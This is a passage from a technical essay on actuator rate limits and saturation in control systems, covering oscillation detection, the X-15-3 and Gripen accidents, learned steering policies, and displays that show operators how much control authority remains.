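The 2 per cent is a tolerance for measurement error, and the command of 2.99 falls within it.

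To warn before saturation, the monitor can extrapolate:

predicted time to the limit = headroom ÷ rate at which headroom is falling

The formula can be roughly tested on flight recorder data from China Airlines Flight 006. Headroom fell from 69 to 13 per cent in 40 seconds, or 1.4 points a second, so at 10:13:10 the formula predicts that the autopilot would reach its limit in nine seconds. It took 33 seconds, because headroom then fell more slowly. The warning would have been early, but it would have come while the aircraft was still almost level.

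The formula is sensitive to noise. If each headroom reading can be wrong by 2 points either way, two readings one second apart can show a loss of 4 points a second when nothing has changed. At 40 per cent headroom, that produces a false prediction that headroom will run out in ten seconds. Taking the readings ten seconds apart reduces the error to 0.4 points a second, but the monitor then responds late to a sudden change.

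When a car enters a curve, its headroom can change too fast for this method. On the sudden 360 m curve, headroom falls from 100 to 17 per cent in half a second, and by then the formula predicts saturation within a tenth of a second. Using the road ahead gives a better prediction. If the camera or a map gives the radius 100 m in advance, the software can compute *v*²/*R* and compare it with the limit 3.3 seconds before the car reaches the curve.

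### How a rate limit becomes a delay

Suppose a controller commands a control surface to swing 10° either way at 6 radians per second, a little less than one full cycle a second. The command, 10 sin(6*t*), changes at up to 10 × 6 = 60° per second, but the actuator can move at only 25° per second. It runs at full speed in one direction until its position matches the command, which has already reversed, and then runs at full speed the other way, so its position traces a triangle wave.

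One cycle lasts 2π/6 = 1.05 seconds. The surface moves from the middle of its swing to its peak in a quarter of that time, 0.26 seconds, so at 25° per second it covers 6.5°. The command peaks at 10°, and the surface reverses when the command has dropped to 6.5°. A sine wave falls to 65 per cent of its peak 49° after the peak, counting a whole cycle as 360°. The surface therefore lags the command by 49°, or 0.14 seconds.

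Klyde and Mitchell give general formulas for a command of amplitude *A* and frequency *ω* and a rate limit *V*. The ratio of the actuator's peak to the command's peak is *K* = π*V*/(2*Aω*), and the lag is the angle whose cosine is *K*. These formulas apply when the actuator runs at full speed throughout the cycle, which requires *V* to be below about 54 per cent of the command's peak rate. The table shows the results for larger and smaller commands at the same frequency.

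| Command, either way | Peak rate needed | Surface movement, either way | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 24°/s | 4° | none | none |
| 8° | 48°/s | 6.5° | 35° | 0.10 s |
| 10° | 60°/s | 6.5° | 49° | 0.14 s |
| 20° | 120°/s | 6.5° | 71° | 0.21 s |
| 40° | 240°/s | 6.5° | 81° | 0.23 s |

If a pilot sees too little response and moves the stick twice as far, the surface moves no further and responds later. For a surface that can travel 20°, a gauge of size headroom never falls below 67 per cent in the last four rows of the table, even though rate headroom is zero.

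### How delay becomes oscillation

Feedback steadies a machine when the correction arrives in time to oppose the error. If it arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the error and adds to the oscillation. Engineers call the extra lag a loop can tolerate before this happens its phase margin. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft*, give 45° as a typical phase margin for the JAS 39 Gripen fighter.

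A lag of 49° exceeds that margin, but the rate limit also shrinks the response, which works against an oscillation. A calculation has to include both the lag and the smaller response.

An invented craft has an angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared, equal to the angle of its control surface in degrees. Its controller commands a surface angle of 25.5 times the attitude error plus 4.24 times the error's rate of change, in the direction that reduces the error. This gives a phase margin of 45° at 6 radians per second, and without a rate limit a disturbance dies away in about two seconds. With the limit of 25° per second, the formulas give a self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle, at 4.5 radians per second when the command swings 10.8° either way.

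In this craft the limit cycle is the threshold between oscillations that fade and oscillations that grow. An oscillation with a command of 8° fades because the surface lags less, while one with a command of 15° grows. Tests with small disturbances would not reveal this growth. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) describes the onset in aircraft as "cliff-like".

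An oscillation is called pilot-induced when a human pilot closes the control loop. The X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, had one on its first flight in June 1959. Its tail surfaces could move no faster than 15° per second, and the aircraft pitched up and down at a frequency of 3.3 radians per second as it prepared to land. Klyde and Mitchell show that the aircraft does not appear susceptible to such an oscillation under the standard analysis, which leaves out the rate limit.

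In flight tests from 1997, three pilots flew an aircraft with adjustable handling at seven rate limits. One configuration was naturally stable, and no pilot reported an oscillation even when the limit was 10° per second. Another handled the same way while its controller was working, but its simulated airframe was unstable, and every reduction of its rate limit led to at least one growing oscillation. The same share of time at the limit can therefore be harmless on one machine and dangerous on another.

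In a recorded run of the unstable configuration with a limit of 20° per second, the actuator began to saturate intermittently after about three seconds. By the ten-second mark, the oscillation was growing, and the safety pilot took over at about fifteen seconds. A monitor would have had about seven seconds to detect the intermittent saturation before that growth.

That run also shows the risk of setting thresholds from old logs. With a limit of 20° per second, the actuator was at the limit for most of the run, because saturation caused the oscillation that kept it there. In a comparable run with no added limit, it had stayed below 20° per second more than 90 per cent of the time, so an engineer might have expected the limit to bind less than a tenth of the time.

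### Detecting the oscillation itself

The simplest oscillation detector counts reversals, the moments when a signal changes direction. Two reversals make one cycle:

frequency ≈ reversals ÷ (2 × seconds in the window)

The 10° command above reverses seven or eight times in four seconds. Sensor noise can also make a signal reverse many times a second, so the counter should ignore swings smaller than a set size. A winding road produces large, genuine reversals, but they are usually several seconds apart.

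The second method measures the power in a frequency band. A band-pass filter keeps only the part of the signal near the frequency at which the loop tends to oscillate, and the software squares the result and averages it:

band power = average of (filtered signal)² over the window

For a steady sine wave, this is half the amplitude squared. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, use the same sequence of filtering, squaring and averaging on a rocket's steering command. Their controller reduces its own gain when the power rises. (Gain is the factor by which a controller multiplies an error to get a command.)

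The detector should examine the command as well as the applied action. For the 10° command, band power is 50 in the command and about 14 in the surface's movement. If the pilot doubles the command, its band power rises to 200, while the surface's stays at about 14. An observer who recorded only the surface would see a steady oscillation while the pilot's inputs grew much larger.

Choosing the length of a detection window involves a compromise similar to the one for predicted time. A detector needs about two full cycles to tell an oscillation from a single correction, so an oscillation that repeats every two seconds takes about four seconds to confirm. False alarms also accumulate quickly. A monitor that checks 100 times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each check, will produce a false alarm about every two and three-quarter hours if the errors are independent.

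Simply requiring the condition to persist, the usual remedy, fails here. With a time constant of 0.05 seconds, the gap threshold for the 25° per second actuator is 1.25°. The gap in the 10° example peaks at 7.9° but passes through zero every 0.52 seconds as the surface and the command cross, so an alarm that requires the gap to stay above 1.25° for a full second would never sound. Measuring the share of the last few seconds that the gap spent above the threshold avoids this problem.

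Requiring signs of both saturation and oscillation removes many false alarms, but it can also miss or delay detection of real problems. Klyde and Mitchell note that severe rate limiting can occur without oscillation, and that an oscillation can come first and cause the rate limiting. A team could log either sign alone and respond more strongly only when both appear. The team can then run the monitor over many hours of ordinary operation and count how often it triggers, though those hours may contain few real cases.

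### The X-15-3 accident

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only flight accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. An adaptive controller changes its own settings as it runs, so the X-15's controller is a closer precedent for a learned controller than an ordinary autopilot is, although engineers wrote the rule it used to adapt.

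Only the third X-15 had the controller, Honeywell's MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and the MH-96 multiplied the difference between the commanded and actual rates by a gain. High gain makes an aircraft follow commands closely, but too much makes it oscillate. The right gain changed greatly during a flight because control surfaces have almost no effect in the thin air at 250,000 feet and a strong effect lower down.

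The MH-96 found the value by trial, raising the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly and then adjusting it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reconstructs the oscillation detector as a band-pass filter centred near 0.5 cycles per second. The detector subtracts a threshold from the size of the filtered signal, and a positive result means there is too much oscillation and the gain has to come down. The controller's stability thus depended on a detector much like the one described above.

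Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight as follows.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the X-15 at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | An experiment's electric motor arcs and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins; the bank angles are too large and the nose starts drifting right |
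| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 10:33:39 | He says the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The spin ends with the aircraft upside down in a 45° dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26° per second |
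| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams had poor information. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and he had switched it to the less familiar one for a precise pointing task. Barshi and colleagues find that his later control inputs fit the normal mode, as if he had misread the instrument. The instrument also depended on a computer whose malfunction light was on, and at high altitude he had no reliable backup. NASA's description of the instrument panel includes no gauge of the MH-96's gain or of how fast the control surfaces were moving.

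Staff on the ground had more evidence. The data they received became erratic one minute after release, and the altitude and speed from the aircraft disagreed with radar. During the wing-rocking, one member of the control room saw unusually large movements of the control servos and told the flight controller that Adams had a control problem. The flight controller's main transmissions to Adams contain no such warning. At 10:33:01 he told Adams that he was "real good" on heading, and he answered the report of a spin with an instruction about the experiment and the camera.

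The ground controllers may not have known where the aircraft's nose was pointing. In very thin air, an aircraft can follow the right path while pointing sideways, so its radar track would have looked normal. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended a heading indicator for the control room, and NASA also installed an attitude display there. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had abandoned the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

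### What kept the surfaces oscillating

The older explanation is that the adaptation failed. In one version, large, slow commands drove the electronics to their limits and hid the oscillation from the detector, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. NASA's 1971 report gives this explanation for loss of control on two earlier flights, and Orr and VanZwieten apply it to the accident. A circuit with a limit of 10, for example, turns a signal that varies between 11 and 13 into a constant 10, so a filter placed after that circuit detects no oscillation. An oscillation detector should therefore take its signal from a point before any clipping.

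Dydek and colleagues give a different account, in which they simulate the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifts about 15° off heading, leaves its planned path near the top of the climb and enters a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain begins to cycle. They conclude that the MH-96 could not adapt to such a large change.

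The later explanation combines rate saturation with the effects of the filters that protected the structure. Before the MH-96 flew, engineers discovered that a controller could set off a vibration in the X-15's tail. They added a deep notch filter, which removes one narrow band of frequencies, but it also delayed the signal and caused limit cycles. NASA reports that they settled on a compromise only after lowering the whole range of permitted gains. The filter had therefore already reduced the loop's phase margin, and surfaces moving at their maximum rate would reduce it further. On this account, the oscillation could continue without a failure of adaptation, and a fixed controller with the same high gain could have oscillated too.

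The recorded behaviour supports the later explanation for the last 17 seconds, because the surfaces were moving at their maximum rate and the electrical disturbance had ended 44 seconds before the oscillation began. Dydek and colleagues had no flight data and worked from the radio transcript. Their actuator model limits how far the surfaces can travel but not how fast, so it could not have produced a rate-limited oscillation. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the MH-96.

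Part of the older explanation still holds, however. A lower gain would have produced smaller commands and therefore less lag. Barshi and colleagues name the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. The two mechanisms could therefore have worked together, with excessive gain starting the oscillation and rate saturation sustaining it. Neither explains the drift and spin that preceded the oscillation.

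Dydek and colleagues claim that their modern adaptive controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely, because it recovers in the simulation where the MH-96 fails. Without a rate limit in the simulation, that result can't support the claim. Their journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes a controller that accommodates limits on the size of the action, which is different from accommodating limits on how fast the action can change.

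A monitor could have detected the oscillation, but only late. If the surfaces swung the full 15° each way that the MH-96's servos allowed, each cycle took 2.3 seconds. A counter set to four reversals would have triggered within about five seconds, leaving around twelve seconds. Barshi and colleagues believe the oscillation would probably never have started if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

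### The Gripen crashes

Like the configuration that diverged in the 1997 tests, the JAS 39 Gripen is aerodynamically unstable and depends on its flight computer. A prototype crashed in February 1989 and a production aircraft in August 1993, both flown by the same pilot. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation board (Statens haverikommission), attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

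The second happened during a display over central Stockholm. Coming out of a slow, tight left turn at about 300 km/h, the pilot briefly moved the stick fully right while pushing it forward. He applied opposite stick after about 20° of roll, but the aircraft rolled about 20° past level. As he corrected this, the nose rose unexpectedly, and he pushed forward again. The aircraft oscillated twice in roll and pitch. He then pulled back, and the nose rose very high at low speed. He ejected unhurt. About fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

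Flight International reported that extreme stick movements could saturate the aircraft's computers and that this, along with the limited speed of the control surfaces, delayed the response. Saab's new software included filters that restricted stick movements as the surfaces approached their maximum speed. Klyde and Mitchell describe how the Gripen's revised rate limiter reverses its output almost as soon as the input reverses, rather than only after the two meet. In the earlier example, the surface would reverse near the command's peak, which would remove most of the 49° lag. However, the response would be somewhat smaller, and the filter would add a little delay.

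Other designs give the pilot less movement in order to deliver it at the right time. A US Navy limiter reverses an actuator that is at its rate limit and moving the opposite way from its command, but early versions were sensitive to noise and gradually developed an offset. *Phase compensation* (Hanke, 1998) proposes a filter that shrinks a command before it reaches the rate limiter, so that the limiter can follow without added lag. The German aerospace centre DLR demonstrated the method in flight.

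### Learned policies that jump between extremes

Learned policies can make large, rapid changes in command even when the machine is in a calm state, often because of how they are rewarded. Suppose a lane-centring policy earns reward for staying near the centre and receives no penalty for steering. If more leftward acceleration would raise the expected reward even slightly, the best command is the full 3 m/s² to the left. If it would lower the expected reward even slightly, the best command is the full 3 m/s² to the right. Near the centre of the lane, a measurement error of a centimetre can reverse the best direction and change the command by 6 m/s². Control engineers call commands that switch between the two limits bang-bang.

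The squashing function can make saturation hard to train away. When the network's raw value is 4, a small change in that value changes the command, as a fraction of full scale, by only about a thousandth as much. Training relies on the effects of such small changes to find improvements, so it corrects the policy slowly.

A simple headroom gauge is misleading for a bang-bang policy. If the actuator is fast and the policy spends 60 per cent of its time at full left and 40 per cent at full right, the average action is only 0.6 m/s² to the left. The gauge always shows zero headroom, but the car could still turn left five times as hard. A monitor therefore also needs to measure headroom for the average action and count reversals to detect the switching.

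With a slow actuator limited to 5 m/s² per second, the same commands make the applied action rise for 60 per cent of the time and fall for 40 per cent. It climbs by 1 m/s² each second on average, and after about three seconds it is close to full left. Commands that produced a gentle turn in a simulator without a rate limit produce nearly the hardest turn available. Feedback will eventually reverse the commands, but the actuator then has to travel all the way back.

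### What smoothing achieves and what it costs

Two penalties in the reward address the switching. The first penalizes large commands. If the penalty is *ρu*² for a command *u*, the best command becomes *g*/(2*ρ*) until it reaches the limit, so a small *g* now produces a small command. A large penalty can also create the kind of undocumented limit described earlier.

The second penalty charges for changes, at *λ* times the squared difference between the new command and the previous one. Considering one step at a time, the best command is then a weighted average:

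new command = *w* × previous command + (1 − *w*) × *g*/(2*ρ*), where *w* = *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*)

This is the same calculation as a common smoothing filter, so the penalty has much the same benefits and drawbacks. With *λ* nine times *ρ*, *w* is 0.9. In a loop that runs 100 times a second, this removes 95 per cent of a command that flips on every step. But it delays a command at 6 radians per second by 28°, which would use up more than half of a 45° phase margin. Smoother commands also need lower rates, so rate saturation is less likely. The right amount of smoothing depends on whether smoothing or rate saturation would add more lag in the conditions that matter.

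A penalty during training has an advantage over a filter added later because the policy learns with the smoothing in place. It can then start turning earlier if it has a view of the road ahead. The filter introduces a delay that was absent from training.

A filter's position can matter as much as its strength. On the sudden 360 m curve, the rate limit alone carried the invented car about 0.6 m off centre. If the power steering also smooths the action after the rate limiter, with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the car goes about 1.1 m off centre and its outer wheels cross the line. The same filter placed before the rate limiter adds almost nothing to the deviation, because the limiter is slower than the filter. For small corrections that never reach the rate limit, the filter adds the same delay in either position.

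These calculations show the direction of the trade-off, but the flight experience comes from conventional controllers. After an oscillation on a Space Shuttle landing test in 1977, NASA added a filter that reduced the effect of the pilot's stick according to the size and frequency of his inputs. Klyde and Mitchell found no later reports of pitch oscillations in the Shuttle, although NASA eventually removed the filter after other changes to the control software. They regard such filters as a "patch" on a design whose actuators are too slow. Månsson (2024), in *Influence of Control Power Rate on High-Alpha Roll Manoeuvrability*, notes that traditional methods for sizing an aircraft's controls seldom consider how fast the control forces must build up. A designer who includes that requirement from the start may need less smoothing later.

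## Displaying the remaining authority continuously

Software that computes headroom can show it to the operator all the time or only when it is nearly gone. Norman's call for continual feedback supports showing it all the time, but Bainbridge points out that people stop watching a screen that rarely changes, which supports showing it only when it is nearly gone.

The record of China Airlines Flight 006 gives a rough idea of how much warning each type of display could provide. A light set to come on at 20 per cent headroom would have lit by 10:13:10, when the autopilot had 13 per cent left. That is 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the bank reached 64°. An always-on gauge would have been falling for at least 40 seconds before that, but only a pilot who looked at it would have benefited. In a failure this slow, a light with a well-chosen threshold has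 little disadvantage compared with a gauge.

The better argument for an always-on display is that operators learn from it during ordinary use. After watching a gauge rise and fall on hundreds of bends, a driver knows roughly what a bend looks like when the controller is near its limit. If the driver first sees the gauge in an emergency, they have to work out what it means and act on it within the same few seconds. However, the display can draw attention away from the road, and at 30 m/s a car travels 30 m during a one-second glance at the dashboard. It also takes up screen space that could be used for any other system in the car.

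Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed or a set gap behind a slower car. A study of early adopters by the US road safety agency NHTSA gives some evidence for both positions. Only one driver failed to respond to alerts when a critical event exceeded the system's limits, but only two participants understood that the ACC in their own cars did not detect stopped vehicles.

### A shape that grows as the gap closes

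Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested an always-on display in a driving simulator. Their ACC could brake at no more than 0.28 g (2.75 m/s²), about a third of the car's braking power. They designed the display using ecological interface design, which other researchers had applied to process plants. In this method, the designer identifies the physical constraints that govern the system, then draws them so that the operator can see how they relate without calculating. In their display, three quantities controlled a yellow shape on a 7-inch dashboard screen.

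| Quantity | How to calculate it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | distance ÷ own speed | height of the shape's position on the screen |
| Inverse time to collision | closing speed ÷ distance | how tall the shape is |
| Closing speed | own speed − speed of the car ahead | how wide the shape is |

While the driver's car is closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, the shape is a triangle with its point down, like a yield sign. It moves down and grows as the gap shrinks. When the car ahead pulls away, the shape becomes a trapezoid. One fixed dashed line marks a headway of 1.5 seconds, and two more mark the size at which the ACC reaches its braking limit.

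If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the triangle's area equals the braking needed to avoid hitting it, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the distance. A car closing at 10 m/s from 30 m away needs to brake at 1.7 m/s², which the ACC can supply. At 20 m/s from 60 m, the time to collision is still three seconds, but the car needs 3.3 m/s², which is more than the ACC can supply. The triangle is equally tall in both cases but twice as wide in the second. Separate lines for width and height can only approximate a limit on their product, but they give the driver the right impression.

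The shape also shows how much braking the situation requires, regardless of how much the brakes are providing. It can therefore grow past the lines, whereas a headroom gauge stops at zero.

Twenty-four drivers each made four 20-minute drives, two by hand and two with the ACC available. Seppelt and Lee gave the display to a randomly chosen group of them. They told all the drivers about the 0.28 g limit, but did not explain to the display group what the lines meant or which quantities moved the shape. In the traffic drives, the car ahead repeatedly braked at between 0.75 and 0.91 g for up to a second, far harder than the ACC could. If the driver did nothing, the headway fell from 1.5 seconds to as little as 0.9. In the rain drives, the radar lost the car ahead for between half a second and five seconds, and the ACC began to speed up. Each ACC drive contained 44 failures, but drivers encountered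 them only while the ACC was on.

In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more severe. Drivers with it braked sooner, more often and with a more consistent delay. The drivers with the display had no collisions, while those without it had five.

The display made no measurable difference in rain. Drivers relied little on the ACC then, so they met few failures and braked in response to only 46 in all. The display also signalled the problem badly. Its colour faded as the rain grew heavier, and its shape froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading colour masked the frozen shape.

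As a test of distraction, drivers listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. Drivers with the display answered faster and no less accurately. In rain, they took 2.9 seconds with the display, compared with 4.1 without it. The difference in traffic was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance. So the display did not seem to add to the drivers' mental load. The task is a weaker test of visual distraction, because listening and speaking don't compete with looking at a screen.

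### How far to trust the result

Collision counts are the most quoted kind of result, but this one is the weakest part of the evidence. Seppelt and Lee report a probability of 0.025 that chance would produce the five-to-nil split. Their figure matches an approximate test that treats the five collisions as independent events, each equally likely to fall in either group. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability of a five-to-nil split in either direction is 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625. If one driver had two of the collisions, the evidence would be even weaker. The braking times are better evidence because they rest on many more events.

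The display also had no significant effect overall on the share of interventions that were safe. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 occasions on which drivers switched off the ACC into eight clusters, four safe and four unsafe. In traffic, 34 of the 49 interventions by drivers with the display fell in the unsafe clusters, compared with 31 of 40 without it. The display had a significant effect in one cluster, where drivers stepped in before the worst braking (nine interventions with the display and two without), but one such difference among eight clusters is not surprising.

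Part of the display's benefit may have come from its use as a headway gauge, which would help anyone following a car, rather than from knowledge of the ACC's limit. Seppelt and Lee told drivers to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and paid a bonus for accuracy. They think this is unlikely to have favoured the display, since both groups had the same instructions, but only one group had a line on the screen at 1.5 seconds. The display also made headway more consistent in manual driving, when there was no automatic limit to know about.

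The ACC failed 44 times in 12 minutes of heavy traffic, or about once every 16 seconds. Seppelt and Lee suggest that their experiment may therefore underestimate the display's benefit, because drivers whose ACC almost never fails become complacent and need the help more. That is plausible, but those drivers would also have less reason to look at the display, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

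It also did not compare the display with a warning, which is the comparison a carmaker needs. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, made that comparison with 48 drivers in a simulator. Drivers with continuous information about the ACC's state relative to its limits relied on it more appropriately than drivers with discrete warnings, intervened before failures more often and understood the system better. A second experiment compared a visual display, a sound and both together, and the combination worked best. These results answer the objection about warnings and partly answer the one about having to look at a display, since drivers can hear a sound without looking. They do not show whether a driver would still notice the display, or tolerate the sound, after a year of commuting.

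### Putting the limit where drivers would brake anyway

A designer can also consider moving a limit that drivers need a display to locate. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, divide speed control into three skills: holding a speed, following a car at a comfortable distance, and braking to avoid a collision. Drivers already know when to switch from the first two to the third. An ACC that does only the first two reaches its limit when an attentive driver would brake anyway, so the limit needs little explanation.

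A stronger ACC can therefore be harder to supervise. If it brakes fairly hard, but not hard enough for an emergency, its limit lies somewhere inside the third skill, where drivers have no experience of a boundary. Goodrich and Boer cite an earlier simulator study by Nilsson in which most users of an ACC with some active braking waited for a warning before they intervened. Goodrich and Boer call this a "wait and see" strategy and expect any warning that doesn't match the driver's own boundary to encourage it.

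To find the boundary, they engaged a cruise control at 20 m/s in a simulator and had other cars cut in front. They used the moments when drivers were not braking to estimate which closing rates people accept, and the moments when drivers began to brake to estimate which headways people reject. The resulting rule predicts braking once the headway is more unacceptable than the closing rate is acceptable. It correctly classified more than 85 per cent of the samples as braking or not braking. In a second experiment, with professional drivers in real cars on a test track, it produced one false alarm and no missed braking.

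These results show that the boundary exists and that a designer can measure it. Goodrich and Boer did not test whether people take over better from an ACC that stops there. The boundary also varies between people and with their aims. Pampel, Jamson and Hibberd (2020), in *ACC design for safety and fuel efficiency*, found that drivers braked at longer safety margins when asked to drive safely or save fuel than when given no specific instruction. The scheme also depends on the driver watching the road, as Goodrich and Boer acknowledge. They suggest that having to steer keeps the driver's attention there, which doesn't help if the controller does the steering.

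For the lane-centring car, the equivalent would be to cap lateral acceleration at the level where most drivers would slow down on their own. Drivers tolerate less lateral acceleration at higher speeds, so the cap would have to fall as speed rises, and the car would then handle fewer bends by itself. A designer who wants the full 3 m/s² has to find another way to show the driver where that limit is.

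### Limits a pilot can feel

On some airliners, a large wheel beside the pilot's knee turns whenever the autopilot adjusts the trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down without steady pressure on the controls. Pilots reportedly used this wheel as a display, resting a leg against it to feel the autopilot working while they looked elsewhere. The story is cockpit lore, so it isn't evidence that the habit prevented any problems.

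Touch may help a pilot notice that the trim keeps moving in the same direction. AIN's *Icing- and Autopilot-related Incidents* describes a Comair Embraer EMB-120 cruising in icing conditions in March 2001. The autopilot kept trimming the nose up as the airspeed fell, then suddenly disconnected, and the aircraft descended from 17,000 to 10,000 feet before the pilots regained control. A pilot with a leg against a turning trim wheel might have noticed the continued trimming. The turned control wheel of Flight 006 gave no such cue to a pilot who wasn't looking at it. But this kind of touch conveys movement, not position. A trim wheel is still both when it has reached the end of its travel and when no trimming is needed, so the cue disappears at saturation.

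Engineers have built force cues that grow at the limit instead. Aircraft with electronic controls can have a motorised stick that pushes back against the pilot's hand. Klyde, Liang and colleagues (2012) describe Smart-Cue, a system that uses such a stick to signal rate limiting, in *Use of Active Inceptor Cueing to Mitigate Pilot-Vehicle System Loss of Control*. They decided against a cue for every contact with the rate limit because so many false alarms would make it less effective. Their software computes where the control surface would be without the actuator's rate limit and subtracts its actual position. It applies a force only when the difference passes a threshold, and the force then grows with the difference.

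Finding the right kind of force took several attempts. A hard stop would prevent loss of control but might also prevent the pilot from finishing the task. A force like a stiffening spring worked fairly well in pitch, but in roll it made the stick wobble at about 2.65 cycles a second, probably through an interaction with the pilot's arm. Filtering the cue delayed the force enough to make it less useful. A friction-like force, which acts only while the stick is moving, stopped the wobble. Pilots performed best with the spring and friction forces together.

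Even then, information was not enough in the hardest task, correcting the line-up with the runway shortly before landing. The test pilot liked how the force marked out a "trough" of safe stick movement, but no level of force let him make this correction comfortably without fighting the stick. Klyde and colleagues therefore added Smart-Gain, which reduces the pilot's command as the same difference grows. Five evaluation pilots flew the combined system in a Learjet modified to imitate other aircraft. The table gives example runs by one of them, a former fighter pilot, with handling rated on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

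| Task | Rate limit | Without the system | With cue and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a moving pitch target | 10°/s, elevator | 8; safety pilot took over | 4 |
| Rolling to set bank angles | 30°/s, ailerons | 8 | 4 |
| Correcting line-up before landing | 30°/s, ailerons | 10; safety pilot took over | 4 |

Klyde and colleagues chose these runs to show the system's effect, so the runs illustrate what it can do, not how much it helps on average. In the landing task, most of the improvement came from the gain, while the force smoothed the first correction and helped prevent oscillation in the last. *Flight Evaluation of an Aircraft with Side and Center Stick Controllers* suggests that force cues can be too restrictive. In the same type of aircraft, a stick that could not move faster than the ailerons performed as well as a software remedy for rate limiting, but the pilots disliked it.

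A related system, SAFE-Cue, works with an adaptive controller, which is closer to a learned one. Comparing surface positions fails here because an adaptive controller is designed to move a damaged elevator differently from normal, and a cue based on surface position would push the pilot to undo that. SAFE-Cue instead compares the aircraft's pitch rate with that of a healthy aircraft. In simulator runs with a weakened and slowed elevator, the force and a reduction in gain together improved one pilot's rating from 7 to 3 and another's from 6 to 4. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a later flight evaluation with a representative adaptive controller. After suggestions from the test pilots, the developers also built a visual warning, which is the subject of *Preliminary Evaluation of the SAFE-Cue Warning Display for Loss of Control Mitigation*.

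SAFE-Cue compares pitch rates, so the stick gives no cue while the adaptive controller is compensating successfully, even if little authority remains. A cue that compensation has begun to fail is useful to a pilot flying by hand, but someone supervising a learned controller also needs to see how much authority the controller is using before that happens.

### When many limits bind at once

A refinery controller may move dozens of valves together, so a single bar can't show how much action it has left. Many refineries use model predictive control, in which software predicts how the process will respond and repeatedly chooses the best set of moves within the limits. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed the work of people who supervise these controllers and criticised displays built on tables of numbers. They designed a decision support system, the MPC Elucidator,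 to make the controller's behaviour easier to follow.

When a table lists a valve at 91 per cent open, with limits of 20 and 95, the operator has to subtract to find the headroom, repeat this for every other row and remember the results. A mark drawn between two end stops shows the headroom at a glance, and a column of such marks shows which valves have reached their limits.

Zero headroom is also normal in these plants. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on a refinery case describe the controller's aim as maximising production while minimising utility costs. The cheapest or most productive operating point is usually at one or more limits, so a display that turned red at every limit would be red most of the time.

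A more useful measure is how many actuators are still free, meaning not at their limits. In general, a controller needs one free valve for every quantity it has to hold at an exact target. Suppose it has five valves and must hold three temperatures. With two valves at their limits, it can still hold all three temperatures, but if a third valve reaches its limit, it can hold only two. Average headroom would not show this. If the three free valves each have 60 per cent headroom, the average across all five is 36 per cent, which looks comfortable even though the controller can't lose another valve without missing a target.

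*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* describes newer tools that draw these constraints for people diagnosing a badly behaved controller, and demonstrates them on several industrial examples. Operators need the same information more urgently. Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* quotes a practitioner who says operators quickly lose the feeling for how far to move the valves once the controller is out of service. A display that always shows what the controller is doing with each valve might preserve some of that feeling.

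### A display for the lane-centring car

The display for the invented lane-centring car should mainly show the lateral acceleration the road requires, *v*²/*R*, as a bar against the effective limit. Unlike headroom or the policy's command, this quantity keeps changing after the car has reached its limit. A solid part of the bar should show the action the car is applying now, and an outline should show the tightest curve in view. The bar should extend left or right from the centre, since a safety filter may allow much more steering one way than the other.

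The bar should have a fixed scale in metres per second squared, with a mark that moves as the limit changes. It needs no numbers, because drivers don't think in those units. Suppose the car is on the 360 m curve at 30 m/s, applying 2.5 m/s², when the steering motor warms up and the limit falls from 3.0 to 2.6 m/s². On the fixed scale, the bar stays where it is and the mark moves towards it, so the driver can see that the limit has fallen. A bar showing a percentage of the limit would jump from 83% to 96%, as it could if the curve had tightened. Seppelt and Lee could use fixed lines because their ACC always had the same braking limit.

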